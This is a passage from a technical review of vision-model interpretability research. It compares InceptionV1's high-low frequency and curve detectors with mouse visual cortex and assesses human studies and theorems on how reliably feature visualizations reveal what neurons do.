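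They then asked whether such neurons might mark the edges of objects. They searched more than a million crops from photographs of birds, whose outlines people had traced, for those that most excited each neuron in the model. For 51.4% of neurons, the division between the two parts matched the bird's outline better in these crops than in random ones, and for 4.9% it matched worse. The University of Göttingen, whose researchers took part, quotes Tolias as saying that the neurons respond to "differences in texture or spatial frequency", the kind of signal needed to separate an object from its background.

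In a more controlled test, the researchers kept the birds' outlines but replaced the bird and the background with stripes. The two sets of stripes could differ in frequency, angle, both or neither. For 99.1% of the neurons, the most exciting image contained a boundary, compared with 17% of simulated simple cells and 25% of simulated complex cells.

| Difference between bird and background | Neurons with this as their most exciting image |
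|---|---|
| Frequency only | 39.2% |
| Angle only | 21.6% |
| Both | 38.3% |
| Neither | 0.9% |

If the neurons had no preference, their best images would be spread evenly across the four rows, so 50% would have a difference in frequency and 50% a difference in angle. The actual figures were 77.5% for frequency and 59.9% for angle. Frequency therefore matters more than angle, but many of the neurons are also sensitive to angle, which isn't part of the description of a high-low frequency detector.

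The researchers ran the striped-bird test and the search through bird photographs only in the model, not in mice. The real neurons responded strongly to two-part images, most of which happened to be finer on one side, but the experiments didn't vary the frequency of one part alone while recording from the mice. In the model, frequency also had only a weak effect for photographs. The median correlation between a neuron's predicted response and frequency was 0.09 for the texture part and −0.14 for the fixed part.

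### Was the prediction met?

The group's description of the link has become more cautious over time. The conference abstract *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2022) presented the finding as a variant of the complex cell's tolerance for shifts. The first preprint of *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2023) gave it its present name. By the April 2025 revision, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2025) saw a "striking resemblance" to the detectors of Schubert and colleagues, and suggested in the abstract that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The journal version's abstract has no such sentence. In its discussion section, the group writes that the two-part structure "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors and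 may be a feature that brains and artificial networks share for detecting boundaries.

The order of events favours the prediction. Olah and colleagues named the candidate in March 2020, and the mouse group reported its finding two years later after looking for something else, so it's unlikely that the researchers saw what they expected to see. The two groups did have some connection. "Zoom In" thanks Sophia Sanborn for discussing links with neuroscience, and Sanborn is a co-author of the mouse paper from the 2025 revision on, credited with funding and editing the text. This doesn't affect the discovery itself, because Sanborn didn't co-author the 2022 abstract or the 2023 preprint.

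But the mouse neurons are much more selective about the texture on both sides than InceptionV1's detectors, which respond to fine and coarse texture in general. When the researchers replaced the fixed part with random patches of photographs, the response fell to 55%, and when they used a texture designed for another neuron, it fell to 74%. The detectors are also rarer, making up 15 of the 256 neurons in mixed3a, or about 6%, whereas 77% of the mouse neurons showed the frequency difference. That looks more like a general tendency of mouse V1 than a specialised family, and Ding and colleagues don't report whether the neurons cover a full circle of orientations.

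The mouse study also provides little evidence about circuits. It does include wiring data, from a separate dataset that combines recordings of a mouse's neurons with electron microscope images of their connections. In that dataset, neurons tended to tolerate more variation than the neurons that feed them. The average increase was 0.16 on the researchers' index, only slightly above the 0.14 for pairs of neurons that ran close together without connecting ($P=0.04$), and the result comes from 19 input neurons. In InceptionV1, boundary detectors likewise tolerate more variation than their inputs, since they accept a change of texture in either direction. But this similarity provides no evidence about whether mouse neurons add up separate detections of fine and coarse texture, the mechanism Schubert and colleagues found in four artificial networks.

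The prediction came true loosely. After the Circuits group found high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks, researchers learned that many neurons in mouse V1 respond best when fine texture meets a coarser pattern. This is real evidence for universality, but well short of "extremely strong", because the match is approximate and nobody specified in advance what would count as a match. InceptionV1's early layers contain dozens of families of features, so a newly found kind of cell has a fair chance of resembling one of them. The evidence also covers only mice, and Ding and colleagues note that V1 in monkeys and other primates has important differences.

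Two experiments would improve the comparison. The first is cheaper and needs no animals. Researchers could use the mouse group's procedure to generate 20 varied images for each of the fifteen mixed3a neurons, and check whether one side of the images stays fixed while the other changes. They could also record from V1 while showing mice rotated versions of the drawn images that Schubert and colleagues used, which have a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. If some neurons respond only within a limited range of orientations, regardless of the textures, the mouse has high-low frequency detectors in the sense that Olah and colleagues meant.

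## How well people predict neurons from feature visualizations

Feature visualizations were some of the first evidence for curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, and the claim that other networks contain the same neurons depends on them even more. When the Circuits thread began, nobody had measured how much people learn from these images about a neuron in the middle of a network. A group centred on Tübingen, Germany, has since run most of the experiments. It reasons that people who understand a neuron should be able to predict how it responds to a photograph they haven't seen.

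### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people predict InceptionV1 neurons from feature visualizations in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used the Circuits group's own software and trained weights, so the error that Gorton found in the PyTorch copy doesn't affect their results.

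One neuron in the experiment was number 189 of mixed3a. The participant sees nine example images that strongly activate the neuron on one side of the screen and nine that have the opposite effect on the other. Between them are two new photographs, one from near the top of the neuron's ranking of 50,000 photographs and one from the bottom. The participant has to pick the one that belongs with the strongly activating examples, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The clue seems to be the direction of stripes, which are horizontal in one set of examples and vertical in the other. The participant clicks a number from 1 to 3 to show how confident they are, and the screen then shows the right answer.

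The examples were either feature visualizations or photographs. Eight of the ten participants got neuron 189 right with photographs, and seven did with visualizations. The direction of the stripes was surprisingly unclear in the visualizations.

All ten participants in this experiment knew about convolutional networks. They judged 45 neurons from InceptionV1's nine Inception modules. Borowski and colleagues drew 36 at random, one from each branch of each module, and picked the other nine because they looked easy to interpret. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with visualizations and 92% with photographs, which were meant only as a simple baseline. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. With no examples, they were close to chance.

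The gap was wider in a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 neurons. With nine examples of each kind, accuracy was 72% for visualizations and 91% for photographs. With a single strongly activating example, it was 65% and 73%. The group later repeated the comparison online with 260 people, and accuracy was 65% for visualizations and 84% for photographs.

Borowski and colleagues also checked whether published visualizations look better than typical ones because researchers choose the best. People did slightly better on hand-picked neurons, but the difference was significant in only one of the statistical tests.

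One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that this is the right test because researchers mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. That is reasonable, but the objection still affects how to interpret the 92%. If a neuron responds to feathers, the photographs that activate it most will mainly show birds. A participant can then match birds with birds and be right every time without knowing whether the neuron detects feathers, beaks or blue sky.

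The visualizations have a disadvantage too, because they activate neurons about ten times as strongly as the photographs do. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimisation early enough to match the photographs' activations, the images hardly resembled anything meaningful. The network may also process such unusual images differently from photographs, and other researchers have tested this directly.

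### Covering part of a photograph

The main argument for using feature visualizations instead of photographs is that they isolate what causes a neuron to fire. Asking people which of two very different photographs activates a neuron more barely tests this, because they can answer correctly by recognizing something that usually accompanies the cause. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore asked people to predict how a neuron's response changes when part of a photograph is covered.

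Participants learned the task from an example using neuron 720 of mixed5a, whose visualizations contain bird-like shapes. They saw a photograph of a bird, a dog and some water, along with two copies of it, one with a square covering the bird and the other with a square covering the dog. They had to say which copy the machine would "favor". The answer was the copy with the bird still visible.

In the real trials, a computer tried every position for the squares and chose the two that reduced the neuron's activation most and least. Each square was 90 pixels wide, 40% of the image's width. The experiment covered 18 neurons, two from each Inception module, with 323 people recruited online. For each of five kinds of example, the main analysis used 50 people who had passed attention checks.

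| Examples shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nine feature visualizations | 67% |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four visualizations | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Only the last row differed significantly from the others. The visualizations therefore helped a little, but had no advantage over photographs on the task that should have suited them best. Accuracy without any examples was well above 50% because some patches of a photograph are more likely to matter than others. A person who knew nothing about the neuron would score 63% by always choosing the copy with the main object still visible, or by always choosing the copy whose square hid the plainer area.

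This result is strong evidence against the claim that visualizations give people special causal insight, at least in this form. It is harder to say how little people understood, because perhaps nobody could have scored much higher. The two researchers who designed the test did only one to six percentage points better than the online participants, and even the blurred photographs, which pointed to the important patch, didn't help more. The squares were large and could overlap, and people did worse when the two squares had similar effects on the neuron. The study also had no participants who already knew what a neuron detects. Telling people that a neuron responds to curves bulging to the left, for instance, and then giving them the same trials would show how well people score when they understand the neuron.

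### InceptionV1 compared with later models

Almost all the early work on feature visualization used InceptionV1, so it was possible that the poor results were specific to an old network. There was also reason to expect larger models to be easier to understand, because a model with more neurons has less need for superposition and models trained on more data make decisions more like people's. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared InceptionV1 with eight other models on the two-photograph task. The largest had 89 million parameters, against 6.8 million for InceptionV1, and two were trained on 400 million images.

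In the study, 30 people judged each of 84 neurons drawn at random from each model. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. No later model was significantly easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the two newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse.

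People again predicted neurons better from photographs than from feature visualizations in all seven models for which the group tested both. Comparisons between models are less reliable for visualizations than for photographs, because researchers had spent years adjusting the visualization method to suit InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues reduced this advantage by choosing two of the most important settings separately for each neuron, but they kept other design choices. They made no visualizations for the vision transformers because there was no accepted method for doing so.

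The most worrying result came from a harder version of the task, which the group ran on two versions of ResNet-50 but not on InceptionV1. The two test photographs now came from the 1st and 99th percentiles of a neuron's ranking instead of its extreme ends. Only 12,000 of 1.2 million photographs activate a neuron at least as strongly as one at the 99th percentile, so the new test photographs still had a large effect on it. Accuracy nevertheless fell sharply when people saw photographs as examples, and almost to chance when they saw visualizations. Neurons that people had found easy in the original task were not reliably the easiest in the harder one.

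One possible explanation is that the neurons behave differently at their highest activations than at lower ones. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the activations of each of 15 InceptionV1 neurons formed a single smooth distribution, with no separate cluster of high activations. That makes a sudden change of behaviour less likely but doesn't exclude it, since two kinds of image can produce overlapping activations. A simpler explanation is that people had learned to recognise extreme cases but couldn't grade milder ones.

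### A score that needs no people

Testing every neuron in InceptionV1 with people would cost about $25,000, and most later models are far larger. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, published in 2024, replaced the participants with a program that compares images. The program uses DreamSim, a measure of similarity that its developers trained to agree with human judgements. The probability that the program makes the right choice is

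$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

Here $q^+$ is the test photograph that activates the neuron strongly and $q^-$ is the other one. $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the two sets of examples, and $s$ is the average similarity between a photograph and a set. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and the constant $\alpha$ controls how quickly the program's confidence rises.

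In an invented example, $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating examples and 0.3 to the others, while $q^-$ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. The sum in the brackets is 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.35 + 0.45 = 0.4. If $\alpha$ is 5, the probability is $\sigma(2)$, or about 88%. If each photograph were equally similar to both sets, the sum would be zero and the probability 50%. A neuron's score is the average probability over 20 such pairs.

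The scores correlated at 0.80 with the human results for individual neurons. The group estimated that noise in the human results would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. To check the score on new cases, the researchers picked the neurons in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 that were predicted to be easiest and hardest, and tested 236 people on them. As predicted, people did best on the highest-scoring neurons and worst on the lowest-scoring ones.

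The group then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 models, and InceptionV1 was the most interpretable. Average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of around −0.5. These results are in some tension with Cammarata's recent report that ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's architecture make its neurons easier to interpret. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since Cammarata changed one network while keeping its size and training data fixed, and the 835 models differ in many ways at once.

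The score measures only how alike two pictures look, yet it reproduces the human results almost as well as the noise allows. The task may therefore measure mainly whether the photographs that most activate a neuron resemble one another. The training results suggest the same. In a ResNet-50, the average score was above chance before any training, when the neurons seemed to depend heavily on colour. It peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then fell as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones. A high score can therefore reflect a neuron's simplicity rather than a single well-defined function.

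The group also compared one layer's neurons with features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder and found no systematic difference in scores. This exploratory test does not support the idea that autoencoder features in image models are generally easier to recognise than neurons.

### Newer visualizations and newer models

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a later version of the covering task, with 174 participants and three networks, including a vision transformer. It compares the older visualization method with a newer one called MACO. People's accuracy depended on both the method and the network. However, the neurons all came from the output layer, where each one stands for a class such as a breed of dog, so the experiment provides little evidence about neurons in the middle of a network.

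*VITAL* (2025) introduced another method that tries to make the activations inside the network resemble those produced by real photographs. Its study of 58 people included inner neurons. VITAL's images did best both when participants judged how well a visualization matched photographs that strongly activate the same neuron and in a separate choice task modelled on the Tübingen experiments. Better images could therefore close some of the gap that Borowski and colleagues found. But judging whether two pictures match is easier than predicting a neuron's response, so the matching result doesn't show whether the new images help people predict responses as well as photographs do.

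The most recent large study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), tested sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers instead of single neurons, and didn't use feature visualizations. It analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people, who had to predict where in a new image a feature would be active and describe what it represents. Features from general-purpose models such as CLIP and DINOv3 were harder to understand than features from models of the same size trained on labelled images. A model's performance on other tasks didn't predict how well people understood its features. Features active in a small area tended to be easier to understand, whereas the 2023 study had found no such pattern for neurons. The difference may come from the task, because asking where a feature is active favours compact ones.

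### What the tests mean for curve detectors

The Tübingen experiments tested almost none of the neurons that the Circuits thread used as evidence. Borowski and colleagues list every neuron they tested. Their first experiment included five neurons from mixed3a and five from mixed3b, and their second included sixteen from mixed3a and none from mixed3b. Only neuron 390 came from mixed3b's 5×5 branch, where the curve detectors are concentrated. Neither list includes neuron 379, the subject of the hand labelling, or neurons 70, 110 and 136, the high-low frequency detectors that Schubert and colleagues examined individually. The covering experiment skipped the 5×5 branches.

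The results for other early neurons are mixed. Borowski and colleagues expected visualizations to work better in the lower layers, where the patterns are simple, but people found mixed3a slightly harder than most layers. In the covering experiment, people did clearly worse than chance on only one neuron, which was in mixed3b. The problem with neuron 189 is especially relevant because the direction of a line or curve is what distinguishes one curve detector from another. Borowski and colleagues thought that the setting that forces visualizations to differ, and the lack of tuning for each layer, might explain such unclear images.

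Testing the curve neurons in the same way would also require a different measure of activation. The Tübingen group averages a neuron's activation over the whole image, and Borowski and colleagues did so before the ReLU, when negative values still count. This suits neurons that respond to texture, but not neurons that fire in only a few places. Neuron 379 has 784 positions on its grid and an average value of about −200. If a photograph with one perfect curve gives 400 at five positions and −200 everywhere else, its average is −196. A photograph that gives −150 at every position has a higher average, even though it never makes the neuron fire. A clock face would also have a lowered average, because the far side of the circle is an opposing curve. Using crops the size of the neuron's field of view would make the test fairer.

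It is also unclear how far the results apply to experts. In the second experiment, the ten people who knew about convolutional networks did no better than the thirteen who didn't, and more experience with feature visualization brought no clear improvement. That counts against the remark in *Curve Detectors* that reading the images is "a bit of a skill", at least for decisions made in seconds. But these experts were judging each neuron from a first look at a set of pictures. None had spent months studying a family of neurons, and they couldn't look at the weights, draw test images or rotate a photograph.

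The Circuits group defended relying on first looks because it considered visualizations and dataset examples together to be strong evidence of what a neuron does. In the covering experiment, people did no better with both than with either kind of image alone. A confident first impression of a typical InceptionV1 neuron therefore deserves less trust than the group gave it, which matters for the many neurons in the thread that the group examined only briefly.

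The evidence for the curve detectors is stronger because the group didn't rely on feature visualizations alone. It wrote that there is "no substitute" for seeing how a neuron responds to images from the dataset, and its study of neuron 379 included the weaker firings that people found hard to predict in ResNet-50. The drawn curves are now better evidence that curves cause the neurons to fire than the feature visualizations are, because nobody has to interpret a synthetic image.

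## Whether feature visualizations reflect the processing of natural images

People can misread an image even when it shows exactly what a neuron responds to. A deeper problem would arise if the network processed feature visualizations differently from photographs, because then even the clearest image could mislead. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) investigated this possibility. Three of the five researchers had also worked on the Tübingen experiments.

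Someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualizations no longer match how it behaves on photographs. There is no reason to suspect that anyone did this to the InceptionV1 that the Circuits group studied. Two other results matter more for the thread's findings: a test of the unaltered network and a proof about how much an optimised image can reveal.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

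Geirhos and colleagues ran the test on neurons in InceptionV1's last layer because each stands for one ImageNet class, so nobody has to guess what it detects. If an image optimised for the cat neuron shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

To compare two images, they ranked all of a layer's activations for each image and calculated the correlation between the two sets of ranks (the Spearman correlation). Only the order of the activations matters, so a visualization can't score badly just because it activates the whole layer more strongly than a photograph does.

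For each layer they averaged the correlation over pairs of photographs from the same class ($r_{\text{same}}$), pairs from different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$), and pairs made up of a photograph and a visualization of the same class ($r_{\text{vis}}$). They then rescaled the result:

$$S=\frac{r_{\text{vis}}-r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{diff}}}$$

If $S$ is 1, a cat visualization resembles a cat photograph as closely as another cat photograph does. If $S$ is 0, it resembles the cat photograph no more than a photograph of something else does. For example, if the correlation were 0.30 between two cat photographs, 0.20 between a cat photograph and an airplane photograph, and 0.21 between a cat photograph and a cat visualization, $S$ would be 0.01/0.10, or 0.1.

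The real scores stay near 0 for about the first two thirds of the layers and rise only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". They accepted that a visualization might differ from photographs in its edges and colours, but they expected a match in the middle layers, which *Feature Visualization* describes as responding to parts of objects. They also warned that the later rise doesn't prove that the network processes both kinds of image in the same way.

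The test covered only ten randomly chosen classes, with ten visualizations for each, because a full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. The researchers made the visualizations with Lucent and probably ran the test on Lucent's copy of InceptionV1 before Gorton corrected an error in it. The error would have affected photographs and visualizations alike, so it is unlikely to have produced the whole pattern.

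An anonymous reviewer wondered whether visualizations fail only because they look unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two baselines with other collections of photographs, including NINCO, which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same NINCO class resembled one another much more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs. This only partly answers the reviewer, because it compares unfamiliar photographs with each other. Two pictures of an unfamiliar object could activate the same neurons without matching any ImageNet photograph. Comparing photographs of cats with drawings of cats would test the reviewer's explanation more directly.

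The scores may also be lower because the test compares activations position by position. In conv2d0, each list has 802,816 entries, one for each of the 64 neurons at each of the 112×112 positions, so an image with the right features in the wrong places scores low. Photographs usually have one main object near the middle, while visualizations often repeat a pattern across the whole image. The grid is only 14 positions wide by mixed4a, so misplaced features matter less in deeper layers, which could explain some of the rise in scores there. Averaging each neuron's activation over all positions before comparing the images would show how much of the mismatch is due to layout.

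Photographs of a class also have similar surroundings, such as the sky behind airplanes. An image that isolated the cause of a neuron's firing would leave out the sky, so it should score below 1. But this can't explain a score near 0 in the middle layers, where shared parts such as wings should raise the score.

### What the extremes of a function reveal

At best, a feature visualization is the image that activates a neuron most or, if the optimisation is reversed, the image that activates it least. Geirhos and colleagues proved how little one can infer from these two images about the neuron's response to all the others. They treated the neuron as a function $f$ that assigns every image an activation between 0 and 1, and assumed an ideal visualization method that returns the exact images $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ and their activations $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$.

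A decoder is any rule that uses these four items to predict the activation for a new image, whether a person or a program applies it. Geirhos and colleagues measured a decoder by its largest error over all images. The simplest decoder ignores the two images and always predicts the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. No activation lies outside the extremes, so the error is never more than

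$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

This is their Proposition 1. By Theorem 1, no decoder is guaranteed to do better for neural networks in general. For any decoder and any neuron, there is another neuron with exactly the same visualizations for which the decoder's error is at least this large.

Suppose images differ in only one property $x$, which runs from 0 for a straight line to 1 for a tight curve. Neuron A computes $\max(0,\,2x-1)$ and neuron B computes $1-\max(0,\,1-2x)$.

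| Image | $x$ | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slight bend | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Moderate curve | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Stronger curve | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tight curve | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both neurons are at their minimum for a straight line and at their maximum for a tight curve, so a visualization method could return the same two images for both. But neuron A doesn't respond to moderate curves, while neuron B responds to them as strongly as it can. Any prediction of the response to a moderate curve based only on the two images will therefore be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the neurons. Tilting the flat parts of the functions slightly would make each extreme unique and hardly change the gap. Each function needs only one ReLU, so a trained network could learn either.

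Theorem 2 covers the easier task of saying whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The visualizations don't guarantee a correct answer here either, since a moderate curve produces the minimum activation in neuron A and the maximum in neuron B. Geirhos and colleagues then worked out how much a person would have to know about the function beforehand for the visualizations to be reliable.

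| What the person knows about the function | Can the visualizations guarantee a good prediction? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained to fit data | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No |
| It only ever rises or only ever falls | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downward) | No, although the worst error might shrink from half the range to a quarter |
| It can't change faster than a known limit | Only if the limit is low, and then only whether an image is closer to the maximum or the minimum |
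| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No, apart from special cases |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant, or it never changes | Yes, exactly |

Feature visualization can fail even for a weighted sum of two pixels. Suppose one function equals the brightness of the left pixel and another equals 1 minus the brightness of the right pixel. Both have a minimum of 0 when only the right pixel is lit and a maximum of 1 when only the left pixel is lit. But when both pixels are lit, the first function gives 1 and the second gives 0.

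The theory suggests that simpler neurons should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 InceptionV1 neurons that had human interpretability scores from the Tübingen group. They optimised photographs to activate each neuron and measured how sharply the direction of optimisation turned between steps, since it would hardly turn for a nearly linear neuron. Neurons with smaller turns over the first few steps were easier for people to interpret (a correlation of −0.36), but a second measure of linearity, over the whole path, showed no relationship with interpretability. They called the evidence very preliminary.

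### How far this reaches for early vision

The theorem is about the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues left open how often ordinary training produces two neurons with the same extremes and different behaviour in between. Their result is therefore compatible with the finding that people predict the responses of InceptionV1 neurons from visualizations better than chance. People can guess a neuron's behaviour correctly, but they can't tell from the visualizations whether they have.

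The theorem also applies to photographs. Two functions can have the same five most activating photographs and differ on the rest, so the top dataset examples alone give no guarantee either. The theorem therefore can't explain why people did better with photographs than with visualizations in the Tübingen experiments. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the layer-by-layer test might, since photographs pass it by definition.

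The main limit on applying the theorem to the curve detectors is its assumption that the observer has only the extremes. The Circuits group also had the weights, which determine the function completely, and photographs from every level of neuron 379's activation. It also tested drawn curves of many radii, which is the kind of test that would distinguish neuron A from neuron B.

The theorem matters more where the thread's evidence is weaker, as with the neurons the group examined only briefly and some matches between networks, such as the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV4. Neurons in two networks could have indistinguishable visualizations but respond quite differently to ordinary images.

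It is less clear what the layer-by-layer test implies for curve detectors. The layers that feed the mixed3b neurons are all in the part of the network where the class visualizations failed. But those visualizations were for neurons many layers deeper, and were optimised only to activate the class neuron, whether or not their edges were natural. A curve neuron takes its input directly from mixed3a, so a visualization can activate it only by exciting the mixed3a neurons with positive weights, which are mostly detectors of lines and smaller curves. However, a visualization activates a neuron far more strongly than a photograph does, and some of the extra activation could come from the thousands of inputs with small weights that photographs seldom activate together.

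Geirhos and colleagues did not test any neuron in mixed3a or mixed3b, but their experiment would be easy to adapt. Researchers could collect photograph crops that strongly activate neuron 379, crops that don't, and the neuron's visualizations, and compare the activations they produce in conv2d2 and mixed3a. Position would be less of a problem than it is for class neurons, because every crop would be centred on the same detector.

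### Exploring and confirming

*Feature Visualization* claimed in 2017 that "optimization isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations." In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues applied this idea to curve detectors and took the optimised images to establish a "causal link".

The group was right in one sense. Optimisation is an experiment that changes the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, so the resulting image certainly can make the neuron fire. But the group also wanted to know why the neuron fires on photographs, and the image alone can't show that. In an altered network, the optimised image also makes the neuron fire but reveals nothing about its response to photographs.

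Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network and form hypotheses about what its neurons detect, but not to confirm those hypotheses. They also recommend always combining visualizations with other evidence, such as dataset examples, and cite Olah and colleagues as having given the same advice. The practical disagreement is therefore smaller than the title *Don't trust your eyes* suggests. It is about which of the seven arguments in "Zoom In" should support the claim about causes. The advice from Geirhos and colleagues is another reason to prefer the drawn curves as support for that claim and to use the visualizations to suggest the hypothesis.

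### Newer methods and the test

Geirhos and colleagues asked anyone who proposes a new visualization method to run their layer-by-layer test on it. Most newer work has instead aimed at more realistic images, and few groups have reported a score on the test.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, began with a flaw in images optimised for large modern networks, which contain much more fine detail than photographs do. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Their method, MACO, fixes each magnitude at its average over natural photographs and optimises only the phases:

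$$\varphi^{*}=\arg\max_{\varphi}\;A_j\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)$$

Here $r$ is the list of fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ the phases, $\mathcal F^{-1}$ the operation that turns waves back into an image, and $A_j$ the activation of the chosen neuron. The researchers vary the phases because people recognise objects mainly by phase. They also add noise to the image and crop it at random during optimisation.

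Other networks recognise MACO's images more easily than the older method's. Depending on the networks involved, other classifiers picked the intended class for 48–97% of MACO's images and 20–64% of the older method's. Another of the paper's scores measures how far a visualization lies from photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers, which is close to the test of Geirhos and colleagues. MACO scored better than the older method in all three networks, for example 1,473 against 1,815 in one of them (lower is better). However, the score has no baseline for photographs of other classes, so it doesn't show whether MACO's images would pass that test.

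The paper also reports that, without the random crops and noise, the optimised images activated the class neurons more than twice as strongly but looked less like photographs. Fel and colleagues cite the test without running it, and acknowledge that a realistic image doesn't necessarily explain the network. They add that an informative visualization may sometimes have to differ from natural images, for instance to expose a feature that the network relies on by mistake.

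*VITAL* moves further from the original idea by matching the activations of real photographs instead of maximising an activation. It sorts the activations that a set of reference photographs produces in several layers, then adjusts the new image until its sorted activations match. In a ResNet-50, the network assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended class, compared with 29% of MACO's. On a two-dimensional map of the second-to-last layer, VITAL's images of five dog breeds fell among the photographs of each breed, while images from the older method landed on a single point far from any photograph.

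This is encouraging, but it covers one late layer, and VITAL's main evaluation doesn't include the layer-by-layer test. A good score on that test would also be partly due to VITAL optimising images to have natural activations. Using photographs as references can also bring in content unrelated to the feature. For a neuron in the middle of the network, the references are the crops that activate it most, and these contain whatever usually appears next to the feature. VITAL tries to remove this surrounding content by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the neuron, so the result depends on how good that estimate is. The 2017 method relied on optimisation alone to separate causes from correlations.

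The clearest pass comes from *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which describes a method that Hamblin, of the pruning study, helped to develop. It starts from a photograph $I_0$ instead of noise and maximises

$$A_j(I)-\lambda\,\lVert a_\ell(I)-a_\ell(I_0)\rVert$$

where $a_\ell$ is the list of activations in a chosen layer $\ell$. The second term penalises the new image $I$ for departing from the photograph in that layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method exaggerates whatever in the photograph already excites the neuron.

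*Feature Accentuation* uses a version of the test by Geirhos and colleagues. It reports that ordinary visualizations do badly, while accentuated photographs resemble photographs of the class more closely than those photographs resemble one another. This is partly by design, because the method starts with a natural image and penalises unnatural changes. Without the penalty, the results moved back towards those of ordinary visualizations. An untouched photograph would also pass the test, so scoring above real photographs is more informative. It suggests that the changes strengthen what members of the class have in common.

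The method can also mislead. When the researchers accentuated the school bus class in a photograph of an iguana, the resulting image suggested that the network had detected something bus-like in the animal, although the iguana strongly inhibited that class. They recommend masking the parts of the image that didn't contribute to the original response.

*DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produce images that activate the chosen neurons. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that this restricts explanations to things that words can describe. That would be a serious limitation when explaining a neuron that detects curves at one particular angle. Zhou and colleagues also object to methods that look for a single best image, because that image may be a "super-stimulus", an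 extreme case unlike what the neuron normally responds to.

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimised images for a model that predicts brain activity. The images for successive visual areas became larger in scale and more complex, as researchers would expect, but an image optimised for the face area raised that area's predicted response about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. The method got the broad pattern right, but the individual images were unrepresentative of natural ones.

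Zhou and colleagues replace the single image with a whole distribution:

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is how common image $x$ is among natural images, $s(x)$ is the activation, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the distribution favours high activations. Of all the distributions with a given average activation, this one is closest to that of natural images. Suppose that 90% of images give an activation of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 3. With $\beta=1$, the shares become 67%, 18% and 15%, so strong activations become much more common but weak ones are still well represented.

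In principle, this avoids the problem in Theorem 1. If $q$, $p$ and $\beta$ are known exactly, then $\log(q/p)/\beta$ gives the activation for every natural image, up to a constant. In practice, people see only a few samples. Zhou and colleagues tested 100 features from DINOv3, a recent vision model. Four raters judged the images much clearer than MACO's, with an average score of 2.92 against 1.92 on a four-point scale. Their main experiments don't include the test of Geirhos and colleagues, and a clear image can still fail that test.

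They also acknowledge that a preference for natural-looking images can hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network. Combing may be one such pattern. A generator trained on photographs might turn the bristles around a curve into the marks on a clock face, and a viewer would again have to work out whether the neuron detects clocks.

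## Curve detectors in other networks and in monkey visual cortex

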